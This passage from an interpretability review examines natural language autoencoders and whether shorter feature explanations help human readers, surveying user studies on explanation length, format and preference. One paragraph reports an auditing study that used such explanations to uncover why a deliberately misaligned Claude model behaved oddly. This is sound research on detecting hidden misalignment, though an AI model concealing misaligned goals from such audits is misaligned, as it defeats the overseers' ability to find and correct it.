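However, more training does not always help. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) followed 12 training runs on Qwen3-8B for 500 iterations. Every test score improved in the first 100. After that, explanations became worse at revealing when a book was written and which technique the model might be using on a maths problem, even as reconstruction continued to improve. They suggest that details more useful for rebuilding the vector may have replaced details useful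 to an investigator.

They also tried rewarding true claims and penalising false ones directly. Doing this briefly at the end of training made claims about the input much more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. Doing it throughout training made the text vague and full of hedges. Broad claims are easier to get right, so a reward for truth has to be combined with something that keeps the claims specific. Rewarding brevity also requires a check on accuracy.

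The best evidence of practical value comes from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which tested whether auditors could discover why a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. Without access to the training data, auditors succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one. But the auditors were language models, which can read hundreds of long explanations without tiring. Writing quality also fell steadily during NLA training, which may matter more to people than to models.

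Anthropic's researchers read the explanations for recurring themes and look for independent evidence before fully trusting them. This approach makes sense because the explanations are more often right about themes than about specifics. For Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were correct, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about specific details. Used this way, the explanations are a good source of hypotheses for someone who can check them.

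But more efficient compression could remove the part that such a reader needs. In the Gemma explanations, the opening paragraph gives the theme but contributes little to reconstruction, and under the heaviest length penalty the explanations kept only the last few words of the input. For shorter explanations to be useful to people, training would have to reward keeping the information they want as well as the information needed to reconstruct the vector.

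## Whether shorter explanations help the people who read them

What a reader needs from an explanation depends on the task. People use feature explanations for at least four:

- To predict what activates a feature, a reader needs to know where the feature's boundary lies, including which similar inputs don't activate it.
- To find a feature among many, a reader scans or searches thousands of labels, so each label has to be quick to read and different from the rest.
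- To spot a wrong explanation, a reader compares it with examples of the feature's activity, which is easier if the explanation makes definite claims.
- To choose a feature to alter, a reader needs to know everything it responds to, because switching it off will affect all of that behaviour.

Brevity probably matters most for finding a feature. Someone can read the label "plural nouns" quickly and use it to find the right group of features, but 101 features have that label, so they can't use it to choose which to switch off.

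Researchers seem to have tested feature explanations of different lengths on people for only one of these tasks, predicting what activates a feature, and that test was small. Marks and colleagues, for example, chose 55 features to switch off in their classifier, but they didn't compare long labels with short ones. Older experiments on other kinds of explanation provide some of the missing evidence.

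### The semantic regex user study

Boggust and colleagues compared how well people understand features from semantic regexes, which are descriptions in their formal language, and from English descriptions. They recruited 24 people from their own organisation who work with language models, because such people are the most likely to read feature explanations in practice. Each participant completed an online survey that took about ten minutes.

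The survey covered 12 SAE features from GPT-2 small. The researchers kept only features whose semantic regex and English explanation both scored above 75% on detection, then chose from these by hand, checking that the explanations were accurate and that the features varied. Two features respond to exact strings, one to the forms of a word, three to a category, and two to something in a particular context. The other four need a combination of parts. The English explanations came from EleutherAI's method, whose typical explanation is more than three times as long as a semantic regex.

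Each participant read three English explanations and three semantic regexes, all for different features. Half the participants read the English ones first. For every explanation, they wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss, a phrase that almost fits the explanation but shouldn't activate the feature. If the explanation were "colours in the context of politics", for example, "blue skies" would be a near miss. The participants wrote 425 phrases meant to activate the features and 143 near misses, eight fewer in total than the full number.

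The researchers ran the phrases through GPT-2 and gave each set of four a score:

score = max(a₁, a₂, a₃) − a₀

Here a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the feature's activations on the three phrases that should activate it, and a₀ is its activation on the near miss. If the three phrases produce activations of 20, 4 and 0 and the near miss produces 3, the score is 17, which suggests that the participant understood the feature's boundary. If the near miss produces 25 instead, the score is −5. Boggust and colleagues used the highest of the three activations because a good phrase can activate a feature weakly just because of how the model splits the phrase into tokens.

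On nine of the 12 features, participants scored at least as well with the semantic regex as with the English explanation. On two of the other three, they scored substantially better with the English explanation.

The researchers looked at individual answers to find out why. One feature fires on forms of the phrase "expected to". Its English explanation also described the phrase as "frequently used to indicate anticipation or prediction" about future events. One participant took this as a condition and offered "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to" as a near miss, because nobody in it anticipates anything, but the sentence activated the feature strongly. The semantic regex, `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`, doesn't include anticipation, and participants who read it wrote phrases that activated the feature and near misses that didn't.

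Another feature fires on times followed by "p.m.". Everyone who read `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` included "p.m." in their phrases. One participant who read the English version, "reference to time, specifically indicating hours in the 'p.m.' format", took it to mean any time in the evening and left out "p.m.".

The short form did worse on a feature that fires on days of the week within full sentences. Many participants who read `[:field days of the week:]` wrote a single word, such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The English explanation, "days of the week indicating specific events", led people to write longer phrases, which activated it more.

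The English explanations for "expected to" and "days of the week" each add a remark about how the words are used, but neither remark states the condition that the feature depends on. The "expected to" remark misled a reader, while the "days of the week" remark helped because people who are thinking of an event tend to write more than one word. "Days of the week within full sentences" would have stated the actual condition in seven words, the same length as the English explanation, so a length limit would not have favored either one.

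### Length, format and chance

The study is evidence that people can use short, formal descriptions at least as well as longer English ones, but it can't show that shortness was the reason, because the semantic regexes differed from the English explanations in both length and format. The "p.m." result looks like an effect of format. The English explanation was only ten words long and already contained "p.m.", but the semantic regex showed exactly where it belongs. The "expected to" result looks more like an effect of length, because a short English explanation such as "forms of 'expected to'" might have prevented the mistake just as well. To separate the two effects, researchers would need short and long versions in each format. The study didn't include OpenAI's method, which writes much shorter English explanations than EleutherAI's and could have supplied the short English versions.

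Another limitation is that the survey included only features whose two explanations were both accurate. It therefore can't show how people cope when a short explanation leaves out something important, or whether they notice that an explanation is wrong. This requirement probably also excluded the strongly polysemantic features for which semantic regexes become unreadable lists.

Each of the 24 participants read six explanations, so each explanation had only about six readers on average. If the two formats were equally good and never tied, semantic regexes would still win on nine or more of the 12 features about 7% of the time. The actual result is slightly weaker than nine wins, because the nine features include any on which the formats tied. Boggust and colleagues say they designed the study to learn how experts interpret the descriptions, not to produce another statistical estimate, for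 which they suggest larger crowdsourced studies.

The scoring rule also has gaps. It counts only the best of the three phrases, so a participant with one good phrase and two failures can score as highly as someone with three good ones. It doesn't require the near miss to be close to the feature's boundary. For the feature about days of the week, "the soup is cold" would probably have an activation of zero and get full marks, although it shows no understanding of that boundary. The score also doesn't include how long people took, so it can't show whether the shorter explanations saved time.

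After only a short introduction and an example, the participants asked more questions about how to interpret the English explanations than about the semantic regexes. This counts against the common worry that readers need special training to understand formal notation. But the participants were AI experts, and people who never read code might find the brackets harder.

### Reading time in experiments on rules

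Earlier experiments on a different kind of explanation measured time and varied length more carefully. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, studied decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules that determine a model's output. An earlier round of this research, in 2018, had asked people only to check whether an output agreed with the rules. The 2019 experiments added two more tasks:

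- Simulation: use the rules to work out what the model will recommend.
- Verification: decide whether a suggested recommendation agrees with the rules.
- Counterfactual: decide whether changing one fact about the case would change whether a recommendation is correct.

The imaginary model recommended meals or medicines for aliens, so nobody could answer from what they already knew about food or drugs. The researchers recruited 900 people online, 150 for each of six experiments. They varied the number of rules (2, 5 or 10), the number of terms in each rule's output (2 or 5), the number of new concepts (1, 3 or 5), and how often the relevant conditions appeared in the rules (2 to 5 times). A new concept is a combination of conditions that the reader has to learn, such as "coughing and sleepy, or anxious", which a single name can stand for.

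These are the average effects on the time that people took to answer correctly:

| Addition to the rules | Extra seconds, medicine | Extra seconds, food |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each output | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more repetition of the relevant conditions | 1.9 | 0.9 |

One new concept took readers about as long as five or six extra rules. Only new concepts had a statistically significant effect in both settings. Extra rules and terms had a significant effect in one setting, and repetition had no significant effect in either.

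None of the additions had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people probably dealt with harder rules by taking longer. Participants also rated each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, and the ratings mostly followed the same pattern as response times. Increasing the number of new concepts from one to five raised the rating by 0.7 to 1.0 points, while increasing the number of rules from two to ten raised it by about 0.4. The ratings may partly reflect pay, because online workers who finish sooner earn more per hour.

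These results support the idea that complexity depends on the reader's effort and not just on size. They also suggest that shortening text by naming concepts can slow readers down. Half of the rule sets with new concepts had a name and a separate definition for each concept, while the other half repeated the full definition wherever it applied. The researchers expected the names to help, but people were faster without them, by 13 seconds in the medical setting and 8 in the food setting. Jumping between a rule and a definition may take more effort than reading one long line.

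Something similar could happen with the label "copula verbs", because looking up "copula" probably takes longer than reading a plain fifteen-word explanation. The label might be quicker for a reader who already knows the term or sees it in many labels. Lage and colleagues suggest testing this, and Hewitt and colleagues expect new words to be worth learning in such cases.

If an extra line of ordinary text in a feature's explanation took a reader one more second, as an extra rule did here, it would hardly matter to someone studying a single feature, but someone scanning 1,000 features would spend about 17 more minutes. Shorter explanations should therefore help most when people are looking for one feature among many, which the semantic regex study didn't test.

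In these experiments, the rules were the model, so they were complete and exactly right. Participants never had to ask whether a rule left something out, but readers of feature explanations always should. The analysis also covers only 367 of the 900 recruits. Most of the others were excluded for failing the practice questions, so the rest of the population might find long rules harder than these figures suggest.

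Other experiments in Lage and colleagues' review gave mixed results on whether shorter explanations are better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2017) found that people were less accurate at predicting the output of longer models of house prices. But Kulesza and colleagues (2013) varied the completeness of explanations of a recommendation system and found that completeness was important for forming an accurate picture of how the system worked. Lage suggests in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* that the best measure of simplicity may also differ between tasks, since human results there favoured different measures on different datasets.

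### Preference and performance

Asking people which explanation they prefer is easier than testing what they can do with it, and many studies measure only preference. Their results don't consistently favour short explanations either.

In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) showed people pairs of explanations for a computer's decision to display an advertisement, or to grant or refuse a loan. One explanation in each pair gave three reasons and the other gave six. For an advertisement, the reasons were websites the person had visited or the topics of those websites.

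In the first study, with 216 people, six reasons were more popular for both advertisements and loans. The estimates imply that an average respondent would choose six reasons over three about 66% of the time for advertisements and 72% for loans, if the explanations were otherwise alike. The second study, with 960 people, covered four loan scenarios. Six reasons were more popular in three of them. In the fourth, the refusal of a small loan, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

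Ramon and colleagues varied the breadth of the reasons separately from their number. For advertisements, people preferred broad categories such as "sports websites" to the names of particular sites, but for loans they preferred specific details. How many reasons people want is therefore a separate question from how broad those reasons should be, just as the length of a feature's label is separate from the breadth of the concept it names.

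The respondents chose on behalf of an imaginary customer, and nobody tested whether six reasons helped them understand the decision. The comparison also stops at six reasons, so it can't show when an explanation becomes too long.

Psychologists have found that people sometimes prefer simpler explanations and sometimes more complex ones. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) counted an explanation as simpler if it involved fewer causes, such as one disease rather than two to account for a patient's two symptoms. In four experiments, people preferred the simpler explanation when everything else was equal. Without clear information about probabilities, they also used simplicity to judge which explanation was more likely to be true.

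Zemla and colleagues (2017) tested explanations of real events, using answers from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five to questions such as why college tuition costs have risen. More complex explanations tended to get higher quality ratings, according to the Psychonomic Society's *The Progress of Understanding Explanations*. The answers differed in many ways besides complexity, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment, which the society describes in *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation*. People preferred an answer that combined two causal mechanisms to an answer that gave only one.

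These findings may reflect different kinds of problem. Liquin and Lombrozo asked 544 adults to compare a simple explanation with a complex one. The preference for one cause over two was strongest when there were two separate effects to explain. It was modest when two causes had to act together to produce one effect, and it reversed when either cause could have produced the effect alone. Polysemantic features resemble this last case, because any one of their triggers can activate them. If the finding applies to features, readers may like explanations that list several triggers, even if some of them are wrong.

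In *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, Lim and Oppenheimer (2020) propose that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the thing it explains. A reader who assumes that everything inside a language model is complicated might therefore distrust the label "the word 'on'", even if it describes the feature perfectly. In *On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2020) examine how plausible people find rules, and question the conventional view that simpler ones are more interpretable.

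People's preferences don't show which explanations work better, because people can prefer an explanation that leads them to a wrong answer. *Inside Ockham's Razor* cites several experiments in which participants favoured the simpler explanation even though the complex one was more probable. Longer explanations can also mislead. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan of systems that advise doctors, in which overly detailed explanations increased trust but also made people rely on the system too much. Short or absent explanations prevented this over-reliance but reduced trust.

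The study by Bussone and colleagues is the most relevant to whether people can spot a wrong explanation. If detail makes readers less critical, a long, fluent description of a feature could be harder to reject than a short one with the same mistake. But the extra detail could also make it easier to reject, because readers have more to check against the examples. To test this, researchers would need to show people right and wrong feature explanations of different lengths and count how many of the wrong ones they catch.

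### What crowdsourced evaluation measures

Human raters already evaluate neuron explanations, but the resulting scores measure accuracy, not ease of use. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for image networks in which a rater sees an explanation, such as "lizard", above 15 images and selects the images that match it. The score is the correlation between these selections and the neuron's activations. Earlier crowdsourced studies showed raters only the images that activate a neuron most, so they measured only recall.

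Having three raters judge every image in the dataset would cost about $600 per explanation. Oikarinen and colleagues reduced the number of ratings by picking the most informative images and allowing for raters' mistakes when combining their answers. They needed only 90 images and two raters per explanation, which cost $0.72. They could therefore compare five methods on 100 neurons from each of two networks for $720.

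The best method in the comparison was Oikarinen and Weng's linear explanations, cut down to a single concept, with an average correlation of 0.195. Two methods that use language models to write freer descriptions scored 0.125 and 0.120. Oikarinen and colleagues think these methods scored lower partly because their descriptions are often too specific, since the methods look only at the images that activate a neuron most. If so, shortening the descriptions would not necessarily fix the problem.

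People rated only explanations that named a single concept or gave a single description. Oikarinen and colleagues say that explanations combining several concepts are typically more accurate but "harder to understand", and that they cost more to evaluate because each concept needs its own ratings. In automatic scoring for ResNet-50, using one concept instead of several lowered the correlation of linear explanations built from human labels from 0.292 to 0.179. The researchers measured this loss of accuracy, but didn't test how much easier the shorter explanations are to understand.

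A correct explanation could still get a low score if raters find it hard to understand. Raters made mistakes about 13% of the time even with clear concepts, and a rare word such as "leporid" would probably cause more. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that their method may favour simple descriptions over ones that require specialist knowledge, and recommend expert raters for specialised subjects.

But two raters who select the same images get the same score, even if one understood the explanation at once and the other puzzled over it for a minute. Recording how long raters took, as Lage and colleagues did, would add a measure of effort to the same experiment with little extra work. Researchers could then compare long and short explanations of the same neuron on both accuracy and time.

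### Labels at several lengths

No single length suits every task, so a practical answer is to supply several. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use SAE features to search and compare large collections of text. To write new explanations for features, they prompt a language model for a short phrase and a one-sentence description. They can also request a detailed explanation of fewer than five sentences, which must make sense without the other two and describe how the surrounding text contributes.

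The three versions fit different stages of a reader's work. The phrase would help someone scan a list, the sentence would help them decide whether a feature is relevant, and the detailed explanation would help them predict its behaviour or decide whether to alter it. For the feature about days of the week, the phrase could be "days of the week", and the sentence could add that the feature responds mainly to days within full sentences. The detailed version could mention that "Monday" by itself activates the feature only slightly. Someone writing text to activate the feature strongly could use that detail, while other readers could stop at the phrase.

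A computer can also do some of the scanning. Jiang and colleagues start with 61,521 existing feature labels and, for some tasks, select the features whose labels are close in meaning to a query such as "tone". A person then needs to read only those features, so extra words in the labels add less work. But it becomes more important for a label to contain the right words, because the search may miss a feature whose label is vague.

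Some indirect evidence suggests that people would use more than one version of an explanation. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) adopt the design principle that explanations should include only the most relevant facts. They interviewed ten machine-learning practitioners who were using a tool that explains a model's predictions in several ways. The researchers wanted to learn which way people preferred, but participants often used all of them and asked to be able to switch between them. However, the options were different ways of presenting an explanation, not shorter and longer versions of the same text.

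No experiment seems to have tested whether people do better with feature labels at several lengths. Jiang and colleagues show, largely using language models as judges, that their features are useful for analysing data, but those results don't show which of the three versions a person needs. A reader offered several versions may stop at the phrase and miss an important exception in the sentence below it. The longer versions can also bring back the kind of detail that misled the reader in the "expected to" example, so each version needs its own accuracy score.

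A direct test could give one group of readers only the phrases, another only the sentences and a third only the detailed explanations. A fourth group would start with the phrases and could open the longer versions. All the explanations would be in plain English, to keep the format the same across lengths, and some would be wrong. Each group would predict activations, search for features, look for the wrong explanations and choose features to alter, while the researchers recorded accuracy and time. In the fourth group, the researchers could also see which tasks led people to open the longer versions, and whether the people who most needed the extra detail looked for it.
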